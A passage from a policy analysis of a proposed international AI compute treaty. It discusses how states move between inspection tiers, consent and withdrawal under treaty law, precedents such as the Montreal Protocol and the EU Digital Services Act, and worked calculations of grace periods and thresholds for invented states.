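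The treaty could avoid this by counting only the chips located in a state when it moves up, but also counting the foreign chips that its companies own or rent when it asks to move down. State U's total would then still be 1.2 million. Rented chips have to count because otherwise State T could sell its chips to a foreign cloud company and rent them back. State U could still move down if State V agreed to host resident inspectors at the new site.

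Alternatively, a state could apply to move down and prove that it had dismantled its capacity. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the ships to be scrapped. An AI treaty could list chips by serial number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that sophisticated states with ample resources are the main threat to such agreements, so a destruction certificate from the state's own ministry shouldn't be enough. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed or, if the chips were sold, find a sample of them at the buyer's site. State T would pass this check, but State U would fail because inspectors would find that its chips still had the same owners.

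This is the most accurate of the four designs but also the slowest. It suits ships better than AI, because a state that scraps its chips still has the models it trained on them.

If the parties voted instead, they could see through State U's move, but voting would bring back the political bargaining that an automatic rule is meant to avoid. Finke sees a related danger in making an agreement's end depend on one state's participation, because that state would gain considerable influence over whether the limits continued.

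Under a partial downgrade, only the burdensome duties lapse. State T's resident inspectors would leave, but it would still declare its chips every quarter, submit large training runs for approval and admit inspectors at short notice. If it rebuilt its stock, the treaty body would find out within months, and the resident inspectors could return without waiting for a new legal right of entry. State U would get the same relief only if it also declared the chips in State V and State V admitted visitors there.

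| Design | State T sells half | State U moves half abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, by location, exit at 500,000 | stays | stays |
| Automatic, by location, exit at 700,000 | leaves after a year | leaves after a year, wrongly |
| Automatic, exit at 700,000, counting chips controlled abroad | leaves after a year | stays |
| Application with verified dismantling | leaves once inspectors have traced the chips | stays |
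| Vote | depends on its allies | depends on its allies |
| Partial | inspectors leave, reporting and visits continue | the same, if the treaty body can check the site in State V |

If a partial downgrade never ended, a state that had truly given up frontier AI would still carry some of the higher tier's obligations and would eventually resent them. I would make the partial downgrade automatic after a year below an exit threshold that counts chips the state controls abroad, and let the state apply for full release a year or two later. By then its old models would probably be no better than those anyone could download, and inspectors would have had time to check where the chips went.

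## Whether a state can be bound by a reclassification it did not approve

A state that moves up a tier may object that it never agreed to host resident inspectors. The objection is serious in international law because a state's treaty duties rest on its consent. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 26 requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. Under Article 40, an amendment doesn't bind a party that hasn't accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Whether a state can refuse its reclassification therefore depends on what it accepted when it ratified.

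### What a state agrees to in advance

Suppose State W has 300,000 H100-equivalents when it ratifies the example treaty. Its duties could later grow if it acquires more chips, the treaty's council lowers the threshold, or the parties add duties to a tier.

Advance consent covers growth in State W's own stock most easily, for the following reasons:

1. State W ratified a text that lists the top-tier duties and the stock that triggers them.
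2. It could work out before ratifying what it would owe and at what point.
3. It made a conditional promise to admit resident inspectors if its stock reached 1 million.
4. When its stock reaches 1.1 million, the condition is met and the old promise applies. Nobody has made a new rule.

The small quantities protocol for nuclear material lapses on the same principle. The argument also covers a threshold indexed to a published trend, since State W ratified the formula. But the government would feel less responsible for the result, because the threshold could drop below the country's stock of chips even if nobody there had bought any more.

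If the council lowers the threshold by decision, State W has agreed to the council's power but couldn't know how the council would use it. Its consent means more if the power is narrow. If the council can cut the threshold by at most a quarter each year, State W could calculate before ratifying that four full cuts would leave the threshold at about 316,000, still above its original stock, and that only a fifth cut could bring the threshold below that stock. If the council can choose any number, State W has agreed to almost any threshold. An arbitrator might still hold State W to a clearly written clause, but its parliament could fairly complain that it had approved a power with almost no limits.

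Advance consent is weakest as a basis for imposing new duties. Suppose the parties later decide that top-tier states must let the treaty body switch off their chips remotely. State W could not have estimated from the text it ratified what this would cost or how much control it would give up. States can agree to such open-ended powers. Members of the United Nations, for example, promise in its Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, whatever those turn out to be. But the five most powerful members in 1945 had a veto when they accepted this, and few governments would give an AI council the same authority without one.

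### How existing treaties bind states that object

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) treats changed numbers differently from new duties. Under Article 2, the parties can "adjust" the permitted amounts and deadlines for chemicals the treaty already covers, as well as the weights that reflect each chemical's damage to ozone.

The secretariat must send a proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they can't, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries with lighter duties and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds every party, even one that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. But adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only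 the states that ratify it.

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. In September 2007 the parties sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, and the change became binding on all parties eight months later, as IISD (2008) reported. In 2018 they added small exemptions, such as one for solvents used to make rocket engines. The list shows that the parties use the adjustment procedure, but it doesn't record votes, so it can't show how a state behaves after losing one.

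The procedure is fast by diplomatic standards but slow for AI. The parties adopted the 2018 changes on 9 November, and according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), they took effect on 21 June 2019. Including the six months' notice before the meeting, such a change takes at least 13 months. A stock of AI chips that doubles every nine months would nearly triple in that time. An AI treaty could shorten both the notice period and the delay before a change takes effect, especially for corrections to a conversion ratio.

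The voting rule would also need care. At first, the parties voting for an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol had to represent at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An amendment replaced this with the double majority, as its text on UNEP's site shows. If an AI treaty required the supporters of a change to own half of the world's compute, the United States, with about 72%, could block any change alone, while China's 10% would rarely matter. If a change instead needed a majority of top-tier states and a majority of the others, the United States and China would each have a veto as long as they were the only two in the top tier. In a top tier of ten, six of the other eight could outvote them.

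Neither government is likely to accept being bound by a reclassification it did not approve. Scher and colleagues give both a veto and keep the number of parties needed for a change small so that the agreement can respond quickly. Thresholds set by the two governments could still bind other members if the agreement those members ratified clearly gives the council that power.

Maritime treaties use a gentler method called tacit acceptance. For most of the technical rules in the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, a committee of the International Maritime Organization adopts a change and sets a period for objections. Silence counts as acceptance. If enough governments object, the change fails. Otherwise it enters into force for all except those that objected. This is now the normal way to update ship-safety rules, because changes don't have to wait for dozens of parliaments to approve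 them.

Tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every state that does not object, works much less well for a tier threshold than for shipping safety rules. Suppose the council proposes to cut the threshold from 1 million H100-equivalents to 750,000. State X has 800,000 and objects, while State Y has 100,000 and says nothing. The cut would have moved only State X to a different tier, but it binds only State Y. When a government objects to a shipping safety rule, its shipowners still have to satisfy inspectors in foreign ports. Data centres stay in one country, so they do not face the same foreign inspections.

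Civil aviation rules give governments even more freedom. The International Civil Aviation Organization puts technical standards in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, and a state that can't follow a standard notifies the organisation of the difference, as states regularly do. An AI treaty could allow such notices for inspection details, such as the hours when inspectors may enter or the equipment they may bring. It should not allow them for chip counts or conversion ratios, because a state could then choose its own tier.

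| Technique | What it changes | Does it bind a state that objects? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | amounts, dates and weights | yes | at seven meetings, 1990 to 2018 |
| Montreal amendment | chemicals covered and other treaty terms | no, unless it ratifies | at five meetings, 1990 to 2016 |
| Maritime tacit acceptance | most technical rules for ships | no | routine |
| Aviation notice of difference | one state's compliance with a standard | no, for the standard it names | routine |

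Adjustments are the exception in this table. Scholars disagree less than one might expect about whether they undermine consent. Churchill and Ulfstein's *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements* describes how conferences of the parties have gained new powers to develop the content of treaties after ratification. Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that such innovations test the limits of treaty law without departing significantly from consent. This seems right for adjustments, because each state accepted the voting procedure when it joined. But this reasoning supports only powers that the original treaty describes, and does not give a council a general power to raise duties.

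Requiring fresh consent for every change also has a drawback. *International Environmental Law and Climate Change* finds that the rules on consent, entry into force and amendment hampered efforts to build lasting climate commitments for all states. States have still amended environmental agreements about seven times a year since 2010, compared with 17 new agreements a year, according to a count cited in *Treaty amendment procedures*. Ratification is therefore workable for new duties, which should be rare, but it would be poorly suited to moving individual states between tiers, since several might cross the threshold in one year.

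### Approval at home

Lawyers use "self-executing" in two senses, and a drafter who confuses them could write a rule that binds a state but that its officials cannot carry out. A reclassification is self-executing between states if it takes effect without further action by governments. A treaty provision is self-executing in a national court if a judge can apply it without a separate law. State W could therefore enter the top tier internationally on 1 March while its officials still had no legal power to let an inspector into a private data centre.

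This could easily happen if a parliament approved the treaty when the country had few chips. Its members might have debated only the duty to declare data centres, but their successors would have to pay for resident inspections and make companies submit training runs for approval. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, State W can't use its own law to excuse a failure to perform the treaty. It would be in breach of the treaty even if its companies were complying with its own law.

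The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered the domestic side of this problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 could be new production and consumption and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also set conditions, including that governments take available stocks into account.

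The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts and treated the conditions as "hortatory". The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because the agency had not reduced new production to reflect the country's stockpile. The court ruled against the group, holding that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the American statute and that federal courts couldn't enforce them. It reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval.

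The judges avoided deciding whether the Constitution forbids this by interpreting the protocol as a continuing political commitment. They compared the case to one in which the United States signs a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and diplomats later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody, they reasoned, would think the diplomats had changed American law. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a comment on the case in Opinio Juris, notes that the constitutional argument attracted a lot of interest.

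A reclassification would be easier to defend than those decisions. The court stressed that the protocol contained no details about the exemption, so the parties were filling gaps rather than interpreting the text. An AI treaty that fixes the threshold, the conversion ratios and the duties would leave only a measurement to settle. But an American judge would still need a statute before ordering a developer to submit its training runs, unless the treaty provision was self-executing under US law.

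Congress has handled later changes to the ozone treaty in two ways. Its general definition of the protocol includes adjustments, so future changes to the treaty's numbers become part of the statute. The court did not rule on whether Congress may do this. For methyl bromide, Congress was more cautious and required a phase-out no stricter than the treaty schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998".

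In an AI treaty, a frozen reference of this kind would leave national law out of date whenever the council changed the threshold. Suppose State W's national law fixes the threshold at 1 million H100-equivalents, and the council then validly lowers the treaty threshold to 750,000. If State W has 800,000, it owes the other parties resident inspections, but its national law still allows companies to turn the inspectors away.

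The treaty could require each state to pass a law covering all three tiers before it joins. The top-tier part would take effect only when a minister published the certificate that moved the state up. The final legal act would then be a domestic one, which might ease the American concern about delegation. Since a minister could refuse to publish, the treaty should count refusal after a fixed date as a breach. Small countries might resent having to legislate for inspectors they may never receive, but a model law from the secretariat would save them most of the work.

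The same law should cover rulings on contested reclassifications. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts. Without legislation, a ruling by the AI treaty's panel would probably not be enforceable there either.

### Limiting what follows automatically

The simplest protection for a reluctant government is a limit on the duties a reclassification can impose. The treaty would list all the duties of each tier, and any addition would need ratification. The list should also limit costs and access, for example by specifying the maximum number of inspectors and which rooms they may enter. Otherwise the council could turn a modest duty into a heavy one without formally adding a new one. The drawback is that the parties may later discover a danger that none of the listed duties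 addresses. This is a reason to write the top tier's duties carefully at the start, when most members don't yet know whether they will have to carry them out.

A right to opt out of a reclassification protects consent more fully, but if opting out has no consequences, the states that most need inspection will do it. The treaty could keep a state that refused the top-tier duties in the middle tier, with declarations and yearly audits, and require other parties to stop selling it advanced chips. A country that started with a million H100-equivalents would need another 1.6 million within a year to keep up with recent world growth, so losing its suppliers would matter. A country that makes its own chips would suffer much less.

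Suspension would let a government pause some duties without leaving the treaty, perhaps during a war, when foreign inspectors might reveal the location of military computers. It needs a strict time limit because an open-ended suspension can have much the same effect as withdrawal, without the notice period. As Finke recounts, Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and the treaty has since expired. An AI treaty might limit a suspension to 90 days, keep chip declarations and cameras in place during that time, and require a vote of the parties for any extension.

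### Withdrawal after a reclassification

The last safeguard is the right to leave. Finke quotes the relevant articles of the Vienna Convention. Under Article 54, a party can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Under Article 56, a treaty without an exit clause gives no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances only under narrow conditions, one of which is that the parties did not foresee the change. A reclassified state could hardly meet that condition, because the parties would have written a procedure for reclassification into the treaty.

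Most arms treaties have an exit clause. Miotti's draft AI treaty lets a state leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state has to describe the events, but it judges for itself whether they are serious enough, so it could cite its own reclassification. Drafters could expressly exclude reclassification as a ground for withdrawal, though a government determined to leave would find another reason.

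Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in 86 agreements that other researchers studied (28th percentile). He chose this period so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outside country building a frontier data centre. He would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

That reasoning doesn't apply to a state that leaves because it has moved up a tier. In Finke's scenario, a short notice period helps the members respond to an outsider, but here the departing state is the growing risk, and the others need time to prepare for its absence. In four months, a million H100s at 40% utilization could complete four training runs of 10^27 operations each.

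Four months' notice may also be too short for the heavier duties ever to apply. If an objection takes 90 days to decide and the grace period lasts another 60, a state that gives notice on the day of its certificate will have left before the first resident inspector arrives. A treaty could keep Finke's four months for other withdrawals and require a year's notice from any state that leaves within, say, two years of moving up. The top-tier duties would then start on schedule and continue until the year ended.

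A longer notice period can't keep a powerful state in a treaty it is determined to leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences that the treaty restricted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many members don't recognise the withdrawal as valid, but inspectors have not been able to use the treaty to get back into the country. No state has left the Montreal Protocol, but governments care less about refrigerants than about weapons.

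Critics can argue that an automatic rule would drive away the states it was meant to cover. Defenders usually reply that those states could also refuse a negotiated change. Refusing would in fact be easier, because a state that rejects an amendment keeps its membership and its light duties. To avoid an automatic reclassification, it has to leave publicly and give up the benefits of membership. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, those benefits include security and access to AI infrastructure, and countries that stay outside can face sanctions and export controls.

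But the reply omits what the other parties lose when a state withdraws. A state that refuses an amendment still declares its chips and accepts audits, while one that withdraws does neither. Suppose, for illustration, that full top-tier duties are worth 3 to the other parties, middle-tier duties 1, and no duties 0. If the state has a 10% chance of accepting a negotiated change, negotiation is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. An automatic rule does better only if the state has more than a 40% chance of staying. If the chance of accepting a negotiated change is 50%, that threshold rises to about 67%.

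An opt-out that requires states to give something up could make the rule more valuable. Suppose 60% of reclassified states would accept the heavier duties if their only alternative was to leave the treaty, which gives the rule a value of 1.8. If the treaty also offered the opt-out, and every state that refused the duties used it instead of leaving, the rule would be worth more than 1.8 as long as more than 40% still accepted them, and exactly 1.8 at 40%. The opt-out therefore helps if most of the states that use it would otherwise have left, but does harm if many would otherwise have accepted inspectors.

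The objection has less force for the two most powerful states, the United States and China. At the example threshold, both would be in the top tier from the first day, so each would have to approve the heaviest duties openly when it ratified. The states that later moved up would mostly be middle powers, which depend more on imported chips and have more to lose by leaving the treaty.

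## Grace periods, total delay and a complete rule applied to example states

A state that accepts its reclassification still needs time before it can carry out its new duties. Resident inspectors need visas, offices and a right to enter private buildings. Ministries have to hire people who can review training runs, and data-centre operators will want to secure their military and commercial secrets before foreign inspectors arrive. The grace period delays the duties to allow for this work, but it also extends the time in which the state's chip stock grows without the supervision that the treaty requires.

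### How long existing rules allow

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the extra duties for very large platforms start four months after the European Commission notifies a company of its designation and end four months after it notifies the company that the designation is over. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* lists what companies have to prepare, including a yearly outside audit, access to data for researchers and a public archive of advertisements.

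The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) gives a company six months after designation before its duties begin. According to EU Monitor, the Commission designated Booking on 13 May 2024, and Booking's duties began on 14 November. A company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. Without a dispute, duties begin within about ten months of the company meeting the thresholds, although one of the thresholds covers three financial years.

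The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a ten-year grace period for the first group of chemicals. UNEP's *Special situation of developing countries* gives a stepped schedule for HCFCs, a later group. From 2013, consumption could not exceed its 2009–10 average. The limit fell to 90% of that average in 2015, 65% in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025, and it reaches zero in 2030, apart from small exemptions.

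| Rule | Grace period | Growth meanwhile of a stock that doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 4 months | 1.4-fold |
| Digital Markets Act | 6 months | 1.6-fold |
| Montreal Protocol, first chemicals | 10 years | about 10,000-fold |

Ten years made sense for countries that had to replace refrigerators and rebuild factories, but it would make an AI tier meaningless. The protocol's steps are more useful, because duties in an AI treaty don't all need the same preparation either. A state that already declares its chips every quarter can immediately switch to monthly declarations and start reporting planned training runs, which takes little more than a form. Cameras and seals might take two months, resident inspectors six, and building work to protect sensitive rooms a year.

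Scher and colleagues plan to introduce their whole agreement in a similar order, with transparency and confidence-building first and more demanding measures later, because they think governments don't yet have the political will for the rest. When a single state moves up a tier, the reason for this order is practical, and the later steps should have fixed dates.

Poor countries may need money as well as time. The Montreal Protocol states that developing countries' capacity to comply depends on finance and technology from others. A country that can't meet its obligations because this help was inadequate can notify the secretariat, and the other parties can't start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to discuss the case. An AI treaty could include the same protection for duties that cost money, such as housing inspectors, but should not extend it to reporting a training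 run, which costs almost nothing.

### The rule in full

The following rule combines the pieces of the example treaty. To show the drawbacks of caution, it uses a longer averaging period and a longer wait for release than seem best for AI.

1. Declare. Every quarter, each state declares its chips and data centres.
2. Review. Every six months, the treaty body averages each state's stock over the past 12 months.
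3. Certify. Inspectors have 60 days to check the figures, and the board has another 30 to certify them.
4. Compare. If the certified average of a state outside the top tier is at least 1 million H100-equivalents, the secretariat notifies the state that it is due to move up.
5. Object. The state has 30 days to object, and the panel has 30 to decide. If the state doesn't object, loses, or gets no decision in time, it enters the top tier.
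6. Prepare. The top-tier duties bind six months later.
7. Release. The state leaves the tier after its average has stayed below 500,000 for two years, counting chips that it controls abroad.
8. Correct. If anyone proves that the state entered because of an error, it leaves at once.

A panel that needed 60 days to decide would add another month to everything below.

### Adding up the delay

The delay begins when a state's actual stock reaches 1 million and ends when the duties bind. The averaging lag depends on how fast the stock grows. The wait for a review is zero to six months, so the table uses the average of three months.

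| Step | Months, doubling every 9 | Stock at the end of the step | Months, doubling every 4 | Stock at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month average | 5.5 | 1.5 million | 5.0 | 2.4 million |
| Wait for the review | 3 | 1.9 million | 3 | 4.0 million |
| Certification | 3 | 2.4 million | 3 | 6.7 million |
| Objection | 2 | 2.8 million | 2 | 9.5 million |
| Grace period | 6 | 4.5 million | 6 | 27 million |
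| Total | 19.5 | | 19.0 | |

A state that doubles its stock every nine months therefore has 4.5 times the threshold when the first resident inspector arrives. If the stock doubles every four months, it grows 27-fold. The 27-fold figure is only the result of the calculation, not a forecast, because 27 million H100-equivalents would be more than half of the world's present stock.

A real case under the Digital Services Act took about as long. ChatGPT Search averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold of 45 million (The Decoder, *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*). OpenAI reported 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The Commission had begun an assessment by the day after that announcement (Kroet, 2025, *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules*) and was still assessing the service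 in April 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The six-month average passed the 45 million threshold between April and September 2025, so the deadline will fall 15 to 21 months later. The average has since risen to 185.6 million, about four times the threshold, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

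The grace period accounted for only four months of this delay. More than ten months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the designation, partly because the Commission had to decide whether a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine. The article on designation sets no deadline for that decision. An AI treaty with clear definitions would avoid some of this delay, but if step 3 or step 5 had no deadline, the 19.5 months would be only a minimum.

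### Lowering the threshold to compensate

If drafters know the total delay, they can set the threshold low enough for the duties to bind at the stock they really have in mind. Call that stock L, the total delay D and the doubling time d. The stock grows by a factor of 2^(D/d) between reaching the threshold and the start of the duties, so

threshold = L × 2^(−D/d)

If stocks double every nine months and duties take effect 19.5 months after a state crosses the threshold, the threshold must be 1 million × 2^(−19.5/9), or about 222,000, for duties to be in force when the state's stock reaches 1 million.

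The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The nine-month figure is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the computing power added each quarter has doubled since 2024, not how fast the total stock has. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's total stock tripled, doubling about every 7.6 months, and OpenAI's computing power rose from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Growth during the delay | Threshold for duties at 1 million |
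|---|---|---|---|
| New chips worldwide since 2024 | 9 months | 4.5-fold | 222,000 |
| World stock in 2025 | 7.6 months | 5.9-fold | 168,000 |
| OpenAI in 2025 | 5.6 months | 11-fold | 92,000 |
| Hypothetical fast state | 4 months | 27-fold | 37,000 |

No single entry threshold can be right for all of these cases. With a threshold of 222,000 H100-equivalents, the duties would still not apply to the hypothetical fast state until it had about 6 million. They would also apply to a country that had stayed at 250,000 for years. About 8 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China, so up to 36 other countries could be above 222,000, compared with up to eight above 1 million. The exit threshold would also have to fall from 500,000 to stay below the entry threshold.

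A treaty could instead project each state's stock at that state's own growth rate, but this makes measurement errors more harmful. If a state has 900,000 H100-equivalents, apparent growth of 7% a year is enough to put its projected stock above 1 million by the time the duties bind. If quarterly readings have an error of 20%, two readings a year apart will show growth of 7% or more about 40% of the time, even when the stock hasn't changed.

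### Three states under the rule

States A, B and C start afresh here with new invented numbers.

State A has 400,000 H100-equivalents and doubles its stock every nine months. Its stock passes 1 million at about month 12, and its average stock passes 1 million at month 17.4. If the wait for the review is average, the duties bind at about month 31, when the state has 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If all its chips worked at 40% utilization on training runs of 10^27 operations, its developers could complete about 47 runs between months 12 and 31, including about 22 within the grace period.

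Developers may even speed up during the grace period, since a run that finishes before the duties bind needs nobody's approval. Finke warns of a related problem when an AI agreement has a fixed end date, because developers who expect the limits to lapse can use the time before then to prepare for faster work. To prevent a rush during the grace period, the duty to submit large runs for approval should start on the day of reclassification, even if the inspectors come later.

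State B has a steady true stock of 900,000 and doesn't belong in the top tier. If each quarterly reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20% of the true stock, a single reading exceeds 1 million 29% of the time, and an average of four does so 13% of the time. With two reviews a year, whose averages partly overlap, State B has a 22% chance of wrongly qualifying for the top tier within a year, before any objection.

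If State B did enter, it would almost never leave through step 7, because its average would have to be more than four standard deviations too low and stay there for two years. State B would instead have to prove the error under step 5 or step 8, which will be hard if nobody can establish exactly how many chips it has.

State C has 200,000 H100-equivalents and orders another 1.5 million, which arrive evenly over a year. This is roughly the growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, although a country would also need to find the power and buildings. The stock reaches 1 million at month 6.4, but the 12-month average doesn't reach it until month 12.4, after the last chip has arrived. The remaining steps delay the duties until month 26.4.

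A trigger on orders fires at month 0. If the order alone led to the full duties, they would bind at month 11, with certification, objection and grace period as before but no wait for a review. Under the two-step rule for planned capacity, State C would start reporting and preparing at month 0, and the treaty body would count each new site in full once inspectors had confirmed its chips. The confirmed stock would reach 1 million at month 6.4, and the duties would bind at month 11.4, after certification and an objection. This is only 0.4 months later than if the order alone led to the full duties, and State C would not have changed tier unnecessarily if the seller cancelled the order in month 2.

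### Changing one part at a time

The next table shows the effect of changing only one part of the rule. State B's column shows the chance that the state wrongly qualifies for the top tier within a year.

| Change | Delay for State A | State B wrongly qualifies | Duties bind State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 months | 22% | month 26.4 |
| Average over 6 months | 16.9 months | 39% | month 23.4 |
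| Use only the latest reading | 14.0 months | 49% | month 20.4 |
| Review every quarter | 18.0 months | about 30% | month 24.9 |
| Certify in 1 month, with errors of 30% | 17.5 months | 35% | month 24.4 |
| Hear objections during certification | 17.5 months | 22% | month 24.4 |
| Grace period of 2 months | 15.5 months | 22% | month 22.4 |
| Start preparing at the first reading above 1 million | 13.5 months | 22% | month 20.4 |
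| Threshold of 222,000 | none | certain | month 16.1 |

Using only the latest reading saves almost as much time as starting preparations early, but it more than doubles State B's risk. Starting early leaves that risk unchanged because the grace period has nothing to do with measurement. If State A starts looking for offices and arranging visas when one of its readings first passes 1 million, it will have finished before the panel has heard its objection. But State B has a 74% chance of getting at least one such reading in a year, so it would probably prepare for inspectors who never came. A treaty could limit the wasted work by asking only for preparations that take little effort at that stage, especially if each state had already passed the necessary laws before joining.

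Hearing objections during certification also adds little delay. The Digital Markets Act works this way. ByteDance notified the Commission on 1 March 2024 that its advertising service, TikTok Ads, met the thresholds, but argued that it should not be designated. The Commission accepted the argument on 13 May, within the 45 working days it already had to decide on designation. A state would have to object before seeing the certified figure, so it should still have a short time to reply if inspectors changed the figure it declared. The Digital Services Act gives companies ten working days to comment when the Commission doesn't rely on their own figures.

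The lower threshold removes State A's delay but does much less for State C, whose duties still don't take effect until almost ten months after its stock passes 1 million. The formula assumes steady exponential growth, but most of State C's growth comes in one year. For a state like that, a trigger based on orders works better than any correction to the threshold.

Drafters could combine the changes with the smallest drawbacks. Suppose the treaty uses a six-month average and quarterly reviews, with objections heard during certification and preparations starting at the first reading above 1 million. State A's delay falls to about seven and a half months, but State B's chance of wrongly qualifying within a year rises to just over half. Requiring two independent estimates to agree would bring that chance below 19%, slightly lower than under the cautious rule, but would lengthen State A's delay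 by about a month, to about eight and a half months.

The second estimate is even more valuable if errors persist, because averaging doesn't remove them. One team then has a 29% chance of wrongly putting State B over the threshold, however long the treaty body waits. Two teams with independent lasting errors would both do so only 8% of the time.

State A's stock grows 1.9-fold in eight and a half months, compared with 4.5-fold under the cautious rule. To have duties in force by the time a state's stock reaches 1 million, drafters would need a threshold of about 520,000 instead of 222,000. At most 15 countries outside the United States and China could now be above that threshold. State B would still be one of them, even if it never bought another chip.
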